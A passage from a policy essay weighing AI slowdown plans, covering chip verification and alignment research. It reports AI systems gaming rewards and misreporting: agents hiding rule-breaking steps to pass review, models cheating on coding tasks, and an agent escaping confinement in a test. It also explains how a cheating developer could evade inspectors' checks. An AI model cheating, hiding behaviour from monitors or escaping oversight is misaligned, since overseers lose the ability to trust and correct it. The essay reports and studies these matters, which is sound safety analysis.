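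Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of slow adoption is electricity. Factory owners gained little when they replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their factories and reorganised the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. If so, AI's effects would not jump as suddenly as its capabilities, and society would have time to adapt.

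Narayanan and Kapoor also think policymakers should favour measures that would help whoever is right about superintelligence, such as transparency. Other measures conflict with each other. Restricting powerful models to a few companies might help to contain a superintelligence but would concentrate the market. Open models would make the market less concentrated but might make a superintelligence harder to contain. They don't expect a compromise between these approaches to work. They worry more about terrorism, cyberwarfare and the abuse of economic power than about a rogue superintelligence, so they choose resilience and oppose the nonproliferation that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend.

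In practice, resilience means putting defences where the harm would occur. An email filter can catch a fraudulent message whichever model wrote it, even if the request gave the model no sign of fraud. Fist and colleagues also want the government to speed up technologies that help society withstand and recover from AI-driven disruption. This work would be useful even if AI never automated its own development.

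Anthropic has tried to give defenders a head start. It restricted Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, to trusted partners such as big technology companies and banks, and added another 150 organisations in June (Fortune, 2026). These partners can look for weaknesses in their own systems before criminals have an equally good model. This approach is mainly resilience but includes some nonproliferation, so the two are easier to combine than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, at least for a few months.

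Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that defenders can keep up with attackers everywhere. The makers of a browser such as Chrome can fix weaknesses quickly through frequent updates. The software in a power grid or water plant may go unpatched for years because the system cannot stop running or the software's maker has gone out of business. Biological threats are even harder to defend against, since an engineered virus could spread around the world before anyone developed a vaccine. Resilience therefore seems to protect well against fraud and ordinary hacking but poorly against a pandemic.

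### Slow diffusion and the evidence of 2026

AI's abilities have grown quickly. Fist and colleagues describe it as superhuman at many aspects of software development and cybersecurity, with capabilities doubling every seven months in software development and every five months in cybersecurity. This growth doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who never claimed that models would improve slowly.

The economy fits their view better. One reader of *Introducing Plan A* who doubts that superintelligence is near pointed out that in July 2026 the American economy was growing 2.1% a year and unemployment was 4.2%. He saw AI as still mainly a productivity tool for office workers. Unlike most people on either side, he also said what would change his mind. He would support some kind of international agreement if AI pushed growth above 10%, pushed unemployment above 20%, or caused a far more serious security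 threat than any so far.

Anthropic's unmet demand suggests that part of the delay in AI's diffusion comes from a shortage of chips rather than from organisations that are slow to change. That part should shrink as companies build more data centres, which weakens the case for slow diffusion.

The more serious problem is that AI companies can use a new model to develop the next one without first having to persuade a hospital or redesign a factory. AI could therefore spread slowly through most of the economy but very quickly through AI research, where an intelligence explosion would begin. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that even a fast-improving system would need real-world feedback, which takes time to collect. This is a good reason to doubt that AI would soon run hospitals well, but it is less reassuring about hacking or software, where a system can practise on computers and get results at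 once.

An accident can also happen before wide adoption. The same reader said it would be a clear warning if an AI agent broke out of its confinement and secretly copied itself elsewhere. During a test in July, OpenAI's agents did at least the first of these.

Resilience is worth funding in almost any case, whichever other plans a society adopts. But it works as the main strategy only if AI research faces the same delays as the rest of the economy.

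### Using each generation to make the next one safe

Some people at AI companies expect rapid progress and still think it is better to be among the leaders in AI development. Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, set out a version of this view in "The Checklist", a blog post from September 2024. He assumed that AI would probably become able this decade to replace people in any job that can be done remotely, including AI research.

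Bowman divided the work into three periods. In the first, the company would stay close to the frontier so that its safety researchers could study the most capable models. It would also prepare its safeguards and security. In the second, AI systems would do much of the safety research themselves. By the third, AI would be broadly superhuman and governments would be heavily involved, so the company would already have made its most important decisions.

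Until then, Bowman wanted the company to use safeguards that would prevent serious harm even if a model tried to cause it. He also hoped that interpretability would supply some of the strongest evidence for safety cases. But before the last period began, researchers would need to have "fully, perfectly solved" alignment or something almost as difficult, such as corrigibility, which means that an AI system lets people correct it or switch it off.

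Another alignment researcher replied that the post contained no concrete path to that goal and that Bowman had listed no research projects that someone could plan and test in advance. The critic suspected that few plausible projects existed and that they would probably all fail. He gave interpretability less than a 10% chance of cutting the risk tenfold compared with simpler methods. He also feared that a plan to solve alignment and then hand over to the government would lead, by default, to someone building a vastly superhuman system as fast as possible.

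The critic preferred a less ambitious goal: AI systems no smarter than the best human experts but trustworthy enough to take over difficult decisions. He wanted more than three years, and ideally at least five, before anyone built anything much smarter. In the meantime, AI systems could work on verification and other ways to make international coordination easier. His proposal would add a slowdown to a plan that had none, and it is close to the pause at expert level in Plan A.

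The critic also thought the planned security was too weak. Bowman's standard for this stage would stop all but the most sophisticated attacks by states, and Bowman described it as roughly the most the company could manage without heavily disrupting its research. The critic argued that once AI made researchers several times as productive, the company would need protection against even the most determined states.

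Anthropic's policy has changed a good deal since Bowman wrote. In February 2026, Semafor reported that the company had dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The critic had said in 2024 that Anthropic would lose almost nothing by amending this policy. But by November, the company had postponed pretraining its next model, and Amodei was asking for a law requiring every frontier developer to wait.

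These changes suggest that Anthropic's leaders no longer think staying at the frontier is enough unless rules also bind their rivals. Bowman's approach works only if each generation of AI is trustworthy enough to help with the next and there is time to check that help before the next one arrives. Anthropic's 14-day trial wait leaves little time for such checks.

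## Whether AI chips can be counted and their use checked

Plan A and the halt both work only if the United States and China can check on each other. Each government has to find existing AI chips, track the ones factories are still making, and make sure nobody uses declared chips for banned work. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a United Nations brief, points out that developers' own reports are no substitute for outside checks. Some tools for these checks are much closer to ready than others.

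| Task | Method | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Find existing chips | Sales records, satellite images, power use, intelligence work | In use, but not under an agreement between rivals |
| Control new chips | Inspectors at factories, licensed buyers | Proposed, though export controls do part of this |
| Control new chips | Chips that prove their location | Early versions |
| Check declared chips | Inspectors, cameras, power meters | Available |
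| Check declared chips | Slower networks between chips | Available, but little tested against cheats |
| Check declared chips | Network taps, re-running work, memory wipes | Prototypes |
| Check declared chips | Tamper-proof boxes, cryptographic proofs | Proposals and small experiments |

### Finding the chips that already exist

The search would begin with companies declaring what chips they have and where they keep them. Inspectors would then compare these declarations with the records of the firms that designed, made and sold the chips.

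Comparing records in this way has already revealed that chips were missing, though not where they went. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The missing chips, about 50,000, may have gone to China in breach of American export controls. Nobody has proved this, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did.

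Governments would then look for chips that the records had missed. A large data centre needs a power supply and cooling equipment that are visible in satellite images. But estimates of a site's capacity based on its cooling equipment can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and analysts can easily miss sites below about 100 megawatts. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 500,000 of them would need about 350 megawatts before cooling. One site of that size would stand out, but a government trying to hide the chips could divide them among ten ordinary-looking buildings.

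Scher and colleagues would therefore add spies, police, informants and short-notice inspections. MIRI's treaty would gather chips in monitored sites. *Article V*, which explains this plan on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, estimates that governments could locate the large data centres within days or weeks. Moving the other chips could take longer, because someone might have to build space for them. Chips would be hardest to find if a government hid them itself, since its own police would be running much of the search.

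### Controlling the chips that factories make next

New chips are easier to control because so few factories can make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the United Nations brief. Under Plan A, the two governments would tell factories to ship AI chips only to licensed buyers, and both would send auditors to check. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* predicts that the chip business would then face about as much regulatory burden as the most heavily regulated 5% of American industries, and that few people outside it would notice.

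TSMC's dominance helps less in counting the chips China makes for itself. There are no foreign sales records for these chips, so American inspectors would need access to the Chinese factories.

After a sale, a chip could help prove where it is by using a secret key to sign a reply to a trusted server. The time the reply takes limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. The owner would not have to let anyone into the building for this check, which might reveal only a rough location. But anyone who extracted the key could have another machine answer from the declared address while the real chip was somewhere else, so occasional visits would still be necessary.

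Governments can start tracking sales before they agree on anything else. The Institute for Progress wants the American export-control agency to track who buys American chips. Governments would not have to search later for the chips on such a register.

Control at the factory also has to be very strict. In Plan A's story, the world stock reaches 60 billion H100-equivalents in 2034. If one in a thousand went missing on the way to a licensed data centre, 60 million would be unaccounted for, which is far more than anyone expects a government to hide at the start.

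### Checking what the declared chips are doing

During a halt, inspectors mainly need to know whether any chips are training a model. The simplest checks are physical. *Article VII* on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website lists cameras, power meters, and measurements of heat and network traffic. AI Frontiers would also let inspectors question employees, and argues that combining these checks would make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to conceal. That is plausible for a large run inside a company with hundreds of staff, but less so if the government is helping to hide it and can choose which employees the inspectors meet.

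Technical checks would make the system rely less on what people are willing to say. As in the hardwired pause, inspectors could slow the connections between racks by removing the fast network and capping the slower one, which carries customers' requests and answers, at about 10 megabytes a second per rack. Sending one full update for a model with a trillion weights would then take more than a day.

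But developers are learning to train with less communication. If they compressed the updates and sent them only occasionally, the cap might slow training by only about tenfold. That figure is a rough extrapolation from a model with 72 billion weights that about 20 groups of machines trained together. A frontier data centre would have to coordinate thousands of racks, and nobody knows how well the method would work at that scale.

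Reinforcement learning is a more serious problem. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks and developers adjust it according to how well each attempt went. Much of the computing goes into the attempts, which look just like ordinary use of the model. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* describes a developer that runs the attempts on the 95% of its chips that inspectors can see and adjusts the model on the 5% that they can't. The essay concludes that current prototypes would probably fail to stop this.

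The developer would still have to get the improved weights back into the inspected data centre. Inspectors could make this harder by limiting incoming data as tightly as outgoing data, but that would be awkward for services that process customers' videos. They could also wipe each rack's memory regularly and reload only an approved model. An early test took about 24 hours to wipe one rack and left more than 100 terabytes of storage untouched. Keeping the storage drives outside the racks might cut the time to under an hour.

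### Re-running a sample of the work

The most promising technical check is to repeat some of the chips' work. A device called a network tap records everything that enters and leaves a rack of chips. The owner declares which model produced which answers, and a separate cluster of computers reruns a random sample of these jobs. If the declared model doesn't produce the recorded answer, the rack was doing something other than what the owner declared.

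The sample can be small. Suppose the checking cluster has 1% of the data centre's compute, and repeating a job takes ten times as much compute as the original run because the cluster uses different chips. The cluster could then check one job in a thousand. It would have a 63% chance of catching an owner who included 1,000 false jobs, and a 95% chance if there were 3,000. Limiting the size of each job would keep the owner from fitting much training into a few false ones.

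Checking a chip's use by repeating a job works only if the repeat gives exactly the same result. Chips often add numbers in a slightly different order each time, which changes the last digits and sometimes the answer. Some software prevents this, and one developer reports that it reduces performance by about 5%.

Deciding who should build the checking cluster is harder. If the inspecting country builds it, the inspected country will worry that the cluster could leak trade secrets and customers' data. Physical isolation might limit a leak to about a kilobit a second, and copying a trillion-weight model at that rate would take about 250 years. But a few pages describing a new training method would still leak in a minute or two.

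If the host country builds the cluster, the country's secrets are safer, but inspectors can't read the program the cluster is running. They might still be able to rule out training by checking how much data each job uses. A very long prompt takes up about two megabytes, while a large training run has to carry around 10 to 20 terabytes from one step to the next, millions of times more. Researchers proposed this test only recently, and it needs much more scrutiny.

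Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, suggests a design in which neither side has to trust the other's chips. The tap only collects evidence, and a separate cluster checks it. The host can see every bit the tap sends and repeat the calculation to verify the tap's output. Someone could still hide messages in the timing of the traffic or in parts of it that nobody checks, so the taps would have to remove them. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* develops a similar design, in which both sides need to trust only simple analogue parts that they can inspect.

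Cryptography may eventually offer a better solution. A zero-knowledge proof would show that an answer came from an approved model without revealing the model's weights. In small experiments, producing such a proof took more than a million times as long as running the model. Checking only one word fragment in a billion would offset this if each proof didn't also have to cover all the preceding text, which could increase the computation another ten-thousandfold.

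Other designs put the checks inside or around the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) mentions adding small chips that monitor memory traffic and putting whole processors in tamper-proof enclosures. Many chips already have a secure mode that can prove which code they are running, but researchers keep breaking it. China also might not trust a proof that relies on a key installed by an American company.

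### How soon it could be ready and what it might cost

Alexander says in *Introducing Plan A* that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare. He has recommended grants to organisations that are building it, so he knows the field but isn't a neutral judge. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report based on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, concludes that governments could verify rules on data centres "within a few years" if they made a serious effort. They would have to build special-purpose hardware and install it in the data centres.

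The current prototypes make the longer estimate more believable. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the engineering firm Amodo describes its pilot system for re-running work, which covers a single rack of Nvidia chips. The start-up Lucid Computing is testing other methods on racks in a research cluster. A government-funded team there tries to defeat these methods and publishes the results, including the failures. Moving from a few racks to every large data centre in two rival countries would take time even if the technology worked.

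The chips set aside for checking would be a large part of the cost. If they made up 1% of a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, there would be 200,000 of them. At the $40,000 that Astral Codex Ten gives for an H100, they would cost about $8 billion, or less if newer chips provided the same computing power more cheaply. Taps, installation and inspectors would add to this. The total would be large for a research programme but small compared with what companies spend on data centres, so the cost seems less of an obstacle than the time.

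Governments could begin without most of this technology. About half of the proposed methods rely on people, such as inspectors and whistleblowers, and those methods might be enough for a while to police a complete stop to training. Plan A allows training again after a year, and inspectors would then have to tell an approved training run from a forbidden one. Re-running samples could confirm that a company trained the model it had declared, but could not show how capable the model would be.

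### How many chips could stay hidden

Estimates of how many chips a government could hide look inconsistent because their percentages are shares of different totals. Alexander gives the traceable share as 98.5%, but he applies it once to all existing chips and once to China's. The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that China could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute, and at the optimistic end of its range only 0.1% would escape monitoring. The group also models a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents when the world has about 200 million.

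Comparing these figures requires knowing China's share of the world's chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million), or 14% of a world total of 20 million. If that share held, China would have 28 million of a world total of 200 million.

| Estimate | Share of what | H100-equivalents hidden out of 200 million |
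|---|---|---|
| 98.5% traced | All the world's chips | 3 million |
| 98.5% traced | China's chips | 420,000 |
| 0.5% diverted | World compute | 1 million |
| 0.1% unmonitored | World compute | 200,000 |
| Modelled covert project | 0.25% of world compute | 500,000 |

The 98.5% therefore fits the modelled project well if it refers to China's chips and badly if it refers to the world's. The median estimate is twice the size of the modelled project. The model's conclusion that a covert project would need more than a decade applies to a project of the modelled size, and a real one could easily be larger.

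The same percentage also leaves more room for cheating in a country with more chips. The Institute for Progress estimates that roughly 75% of the world's AI compute is in the United States. If that share held, 1.5% of American chips would be more than two million H100-equivalents, over five times what China could hide. Chinese negotiators might reasonably insist on a limit set as a number of chips instead of a percentage.

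They would also have to agree on how to count chips. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in *Securing the AGI Laurel* that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million. That gives China nearly a quarter of the two countries' chips, but a smaller share of their computing power, because American chips are faster. Under a rule that counted chips, a fast chip and a slow one would count the same, so a country that wanted to cheat would hide its fast ones.

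Hidden chips also become harder to limit as the total stock grows. If no more than 500,000 H100-equivalents may stay hidden, inspectors must account for 97.5% of a stock of 20 million, and 99.75% once the stock reaches 200 million. Governments that wait until 2029 to start counting would therefore face a much harder search than governments that start now. If governments registered every new chip from today, they would have to search only for the 20 million H100-equivalents that already exist.

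Even 500,000 hidden chips may be too many for some plans. About half of the 200 million chips modelled for 2029 would be used for AI research, so the covert project would have about 1/200 as much compute as all other AI research combined. The AI Futures Project uses this ratio to explain, in reply to a reader, why cheats would need ten years to make the progress that the leading companies would have made in about one.

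A halt can tolerate far less cheating than Plan A can. MIRI's draft bans training runs once they reach a size that would take sixteen H100s two years. If 500,000 hidden chips could work together just as efficiently, they would reach it in about half an hour. Legal projects would not be advancing the frontier during a halt, so a covert project that would be harmless under Plan A might take the lead. But it would have no enormous stock of legal chips and robots to take over, and it would find it harder to turn a better model into military power unnoticed.

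### Smuggled chips

Smuggling so far suggests that it will be hard to find nearly every chip. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock. That already exceeds the computing power of the covert project that the AI Futures Project modelled, although the estimate's 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated the amount of smuggled compute in two ways. First, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had gone missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. This gave a median of about 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the amount each seemed to sell, which gave a median of about 700,000. The two results support each other to some extent, but both depend on guesses about what investigators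 missed. Epoch AI assumes that investigators detect between 10% and 80% of smuggled compute, and it bases the most likely figure on evidence from tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Some smuggled chips could still be counted under an agreement. Most are probably in ordinary data centres, where Chinese companies use them, and selling them is legal within China. The Chinese government could order the owners to declare them if it wanted the agreement to work. If it wanted to cheat, though, these would be the best chips to hide, because the American sales records end with a front company in another country. The largest alleged scheme sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to such a company, and prosecutors believe most of them went on to China.

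Investigators who catch a smuggler can often reconstruct his earlier deals, so they may still discover some old shipments. A government running a covert project could reduce that risk by buying from many small dealers, but it would then have to trust all of them to keep quiet.

### Consumer hardware and scattered sites

Plan A leaves ordinary computers mostly unregulated. No phone or laptop contains a $40,000 chip, so Astral Codex Ten argues that buyers of cheaper devices need not worry about chip regulation. A covert project could try to use gaming cards instead, but it would need well over a million of them to match 500,000 H100s, and each card would have less memory and much slower links to the others. Consumer hardware is therefore a minor risk for now, but the risk would grow if dangerous models needed far less compute.

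Training across many sites is a more immediate concern, because it allows several modest data centres to work as one. No single site then has to be conspicuous, so satellites are less useful. The register of chips is much less affected, because a hidden chip is unaccounted for wherever it is. This is a good reason to track chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret data centres later.

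Chips could also be hidden in small clusters. MIRI's draft lets people keep clusters of up to 16 H100s without registering them. Hiding 500,000 chips this way would take more than 31,000 separate locations, which seems unmanageable. Hiding 5,000 would take just over 300, and whether that mattered would depend on what 5,000 chips could do.

### How better algorithms weaken limits on chips

What a given number of chips can do depends on the algorithms they run. Epoch AI estimated that algorithms improve threefold a year. At that rate, the covert project's 500,000 chips could match, in a little under five years, what the 100 million chips used for AI research could do at the start. At sixtyfold a year, the top of the range Barnett reported, this would take about sixteen months. For it to take at least ten years, the improvement available to the covert project would have to stay below about 1.7-fold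 a year.

This calculation is rough. The yearly rates measure the fall in compute needed to train a model of a given ability, and the compute needed to make new discoveries may not fall at the same pace. The cheats would also have to find the better algorithms themselves or copy them from published research. Even so, the AI Futures Project's estimate of more than a decade seems reliable only if Plan A greatly slows algorithmic progress.

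Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips that inspectors can safely miss. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after three years about 18,500 chips could do work that had required 500,000. Inspectors would have to account for 99.99% of a stock of 200 million chips to keep the hidden stock that small. No method available today comes close to that, and the range in Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips alone is about 70 times as wide as an 18,500-chip margin.

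Chip wear would help inspectors only a little. Most chips in heavy use may fail within about five years, so a covert project that couldn't get new ones would shrink. But if better software tripled what each chip could do every year, a surviving chip could do 243 times as much after five years. The project could then lose nine in ten of its chips and still do more than at the start.

As an agreement ages, governments will therefore have to rely less on counting chips and more on finding the people who use them. A project with 500,000 chips needs engineers, builders and a power supply, any of which might reveal it. The AI Futures Project thinks that inspectors would very probably discover a project that size even without new technology. It is more confident that by 2040 they could rule one out with better lie detectors and ways of checking AI work without exposing its secrets, but neither technology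 is good enough yet.

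## Whether safety research can use the time a slowdown buys

Even if inspectors could find every hidden chip, the value of a slowdown would depend on how researchers used the time. One of Plan A's authors argues that people pay too much attention to how long a slowdown lasts. He thinks five well-run years could reduce the risk of an AI takeover far more than ten years in which developers stopped early, kept using the cheapest methods and studied a kind of AI that later became obsolete.

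### Years of effort and years on the calendar

The largest gain could come from AI systems that do safety research themselves. Suppose governments slow AI development for five years but allow systems that make this research 50 times as fast as people working alone. The world would get 250 years of progress at human speed. If governments instead stopped for ten years at less capable systems that only doubled the pace, the world would get 20 years of progress. The same author thinks that avoiding the worst outcomes might take hundreds or even thousands of years of human-speed progress, in which case 20 years would be far too little and 250 might not be enough.

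The example makes the shorter slowdown look more productive than it would be, because AI would not speed up every part of the research equally. If AI systems did nine-tenths of the work 50 times as fast and people did the rest at their usual pace, the research as a whole would go about 8.5 times as fast. Five years would then produce about 42 years of progress. The slow tenth might be people checking results that they don't yet understand. Plan A's alignment roadmap, a rough draft that Larsen and his co-authors file under "Speculative Analysis", treats human understanding as the likely limit. Past a certain point, smarter AI systems would not speed up the research, because people would have to hold the systems back until human understanding caught up with the results.

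Safety research also has to apply to the kind of AI that people end up building. If the world had paused before the transformer existed, researchers might have spent years on safety methods they later had to throw away. This counts against a long halt at today's level, at least if the next kind of AI works very differently. It is also another reason to restrain algorithmic progress under Plan A. When most progress comes from adding compute to familiar designs, what researchers learn about one generation is more likely to apply to the next.

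More time also lets developers accept a larger safety tax. Kokotajlo's main example, in his interview with 80,000 Hours, is the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out in words before they answer. He compares such a model to someone who keeps forgetting his thoughts and relies on notes, so a complicated plot would have to go into the notes and would be hard to keep secret. Other designs would let a model pass its internal representations directly to later steps in its reasoning. People in the field call this neuralese, and humans can't simply read it.

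Kokotajlo supposes that neuralese might be five times as efficient, in which case a developer that refused to use it would need five times as much compute for the same result. If the world's chip capacity keeps growing about 3.3-fold a year, a developer whose compute grew at that rate would need about sixteen months to make up the difference, or about eight if its algorithms also improved threefold a year. On Greenblatt's ladder, a leading company that acts alone has a lead of two to nine months, so this one precaution could use up its whole lead. Under an agreement, every developer could give up neuralese at once, and none would fall behind the others.

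Some precautions take time more than new science. Kokotajlo thinks companies commonly train models on some programming tasks that nobody can solve in the intended way, so a model can earn its reward only by cheating. The companies keep finding such tasks and fixing or removing them, but while they are racing each other, catching every one is not their highest priority. A few extra months would help even if nobody had a new idea about alignment.

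However, a badly timed slowdown could do harm by using up political will and a careful developer's lead while chips pile up for a faster race afterwards. Plan A's author still thinks a simple slowdown is probably better than none.

### From better supervision to stronger guarantees

Most plans for alignment research begin with how developers supervise training. Developers train a model partly by rewarding answers that people or other models judge to be good. If the judge overlooks a mistake, the model learns to repeat it. This problem gets worse as models become more capable, because a model may learn to give confident wrong answers that the judge accepts.

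*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind hopes to use AI systems to help supervise a model, so that supervision doesn't depend on human judgement alone. Developers would use the improved supervision to train the model, and would work out which tasks they need to supervise for it to behave well on the rest. Shah and colleagues consider it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030, so they favour methods that developers can add to today's training process at short notice. They accept that these will be rougher than methods with theoretical guarantees, which may not be ready in time.

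Their plan covers systems at least as good as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves the new risks of superintelligence to later work. It depends on capability growing without a sudden large jump, even if progress is fast, so that researchers have a chance to find their mistakes on slightly weaker systems. A slowdown would mainly help by giving people more time to react between advances.

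Supervision covers only what a judge can see. If interpretability research let people read a model's internal workings, they might find that the model internally represented an answer as wrong. Shah and colleagues treat interpretability as a way to strengthen other safeguards rather than as a safeguard on its own. Kokotajlo would use the extra years more ambitiously. Developers could redesign models from scratch to make them easier to interpret, and change training so that models relied more on their written reasoning.

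Audits then use these tools. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* compares audits to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. A developer trains a model as well as it can and audits it at several points, using several largely independent methods. If an audit finds signs of misalignment, researchers look for the approximate cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again. They repeat this until the model passes every audit. If it keeps failing in the same way, they need a different plan. For example, when Anthropic found that partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 cheated on coding tasks, it changed the training and partly fixed the problem.

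Each time developers retrain a model because it failed an audit, they slightly raise the chance of ending up with one that passes without being safe. Anthropic estimates that a developer with excellent versions of all the audits it plans might repeat this process thousands of times without much harm, but that with only two or three kinds of audit, a handful of repeats could be too many. The process could also be slow, since a single failure might mean throwing away much of an expensive training run. Anthropic acknowledges that developers would then need rules and competitors that left them enough time. At all these stages, plans also call for developers to contain and monitor AI systems that they don't yet have good reason to trust.

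If the audits work, the next step is for roughly expert-level AI systems to do alignment research. Kokotajlo expects that a couple of years of heavily funded work could produce systems that are honest and cooperative, though not reliably in every situation. Researchers might be able to explain, almost as in a textbook, how a system learned what honesty is and which part of training made it act on that idea. They still couldn't be sure how it would behave in untested circumstances, or whether it would make a mistake when designing its successor.

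The roadmap recommends that a company with a short lead pause to do this work as soon as its AI systems are capable enough that, if aligned, they could take over AI research and the safety work that goes with it. Pausing earlier would get less help from AI, and the risk rises quickly beyond that level of capability. The company would use the pause to improve its systems' alignment and their skill at safety research, testing them on tasks as close as possible to the real work. The roadmap assumes a lead of one to twelve months and grants that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably still the most likely outcome.

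With more time, a large workforce of trustworthy AI researchers could look for stronger guarantees, such as mathematical proofs of how a system will behave or new designs that people can understand from the ground up. The results would support the safety cases for going further. Kokotajlo also describes a chain of trust, in which each generation of AI designs a better and safer successor. He thinks a robust solution probably exists but says there may be none, in which case Plan A would keep its mid-2030s pause in place.

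### What automated researchers could do in 2026

AI systems can already do some of this research. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) presents an agent that, with very little human help, reduces failures such as political bias and sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* announced a more ambitious experiment on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI that is smarter than its supervisors. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the open research question of how to train a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. The weaker model stands in for people supervising a superhuman system. The agents came up with ideas, ran the experiments themselves and did better than human researchers.

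Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) published the most detailed evidence in August, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten failures, including deception, jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help), invasion of privacy and power-seeking. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method and described it in writing before seeing any results. It then trained a small model for about half an hour on a single chip, and a separate program scored the outcome.

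The rules were meant to make gains hard to fake. Agents could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model or train on test data. Each method was scored on three to five tests of the same failure, and its combined score was zero if any test showed no improvement. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and they kept one more test of each failure hidden from the agents.

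On all ten failures, the agents' top-scoring method also improved the model on the hidden test. The best methods mostly held up when an AI auditor questioned the models over several turns, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But when agents optimised for only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others, so researchers need several good measures of a failure to fix it this way.

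Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average, to propose methods. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the score and left the model's general abilities intact.

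The comparison between people and agents wasn't fair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. People could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents scored about 150 methods for each failure. The best of 150 noisy results will look somewhat better than it is. Still, AI researchers are useful largely because they can try that many methods. At the study's rate of $4 an hour per agent, five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the chips they used for training. A human researcher's eight hours cost up to $1,200. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction, so choosing what to try may also need less human guidance than expected.

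The agents worked on small models, with two to seven billion weights. In a separate test on a much larger model, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 used about 2,400 training examples to bring an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 close to the released model's alignment scores. Those scores cover only the same ten failures, not all of alignment.

The main limitation is the choice of problem. Chen and colleagues picked failures that already had public tests, so they could check whether a method worked without judging the agent's reasoning. In other tasks, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows, they note that human judges may miss an automated researcher's errors. Anthropic adds that the audits are only stand-ins for misalignment in real use. It also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. A developer would need to know that before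 relying on these methods, since later training could undo the improvements.

The study is therefore evidence that AI could greatly speed up the part of alignment research that tests can check. It is much weaker evidence about work that tests can't check, such as deciding whether a theory of how models form goals is correct. One common proposal is to automate the checkable part first and use the results to help automate the rest. That might work, but if the rest stays slow, it will limit the overall pace, as in the example where people still did a tenth of the work.

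### Models that learn to chase scores

A deeper worry is that the training that makes models capable also teaches them to look good. In his November lectures, Christiano argued that current methods produce models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead. He calls the available fixes "promising but partial". The line of work he is criticising includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer and which he helped invent.

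In the August study, Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 runs and excluded the 2.4%, about 38, in which an agent cheated. Some agents resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by luck. Others built training data that imitated the test, or hid a rule-breaking step so that their method would pass review. The rate is low, and the cheating that the monitors caught did not affect the results. But nobody knows how many cases they missed, and agents that hide what they are doing are poorly suited to research that people find hard to check.

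Christiano's argument also makes better test scores harder to interpret. A model that cheats less often in a test after training may have lost the inclination to cheat, or it may have learned when not to. Shah and colleagues likewise suggest that developers may not want to train a model against the system that monitors it, since the model could learn to hide bad behaviour rather than give it up. Hidden tests and varied audits make this less likely, but they can't rule it out for a model that recognises when it is being tested.

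More time would help developers find better training signals, but time alone doesn't change what the training rewards. Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center, is working on a theoretical fallback in case today's methods fail completely. This research has no benchmark for agents to optimise, so the length of a slowdown may matter more for it than for the work that Chen and colleagues automated.

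### How hard alignment might be

How much time researchers need depends on how hard alignment is, and informed people disagree widely about that. *Putting up Bumpers* argues for extending today's methods. It claims that even without further breakthroughs, developers can almost entirely remove the risk of unknowingly giving dangerous opportunities to a misaligned system of about human level. Anthropic knew of essentially no model, when it published the essay, that had become misaligned naturally and that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. The failures it had seen usually came from understandable mistakes in training.

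That record looks worse after the events of 2026. The essay discusses Claude 3.7, which is far weaker than today's models, and observes that developers had "not yet failed badly at alignment." Better audits might have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face and revealed the message board that OpenAI overlooked for months, so these events don't refute the essay's main claim, but they do show that a leading developer can overlook a problem it has the means to notice.

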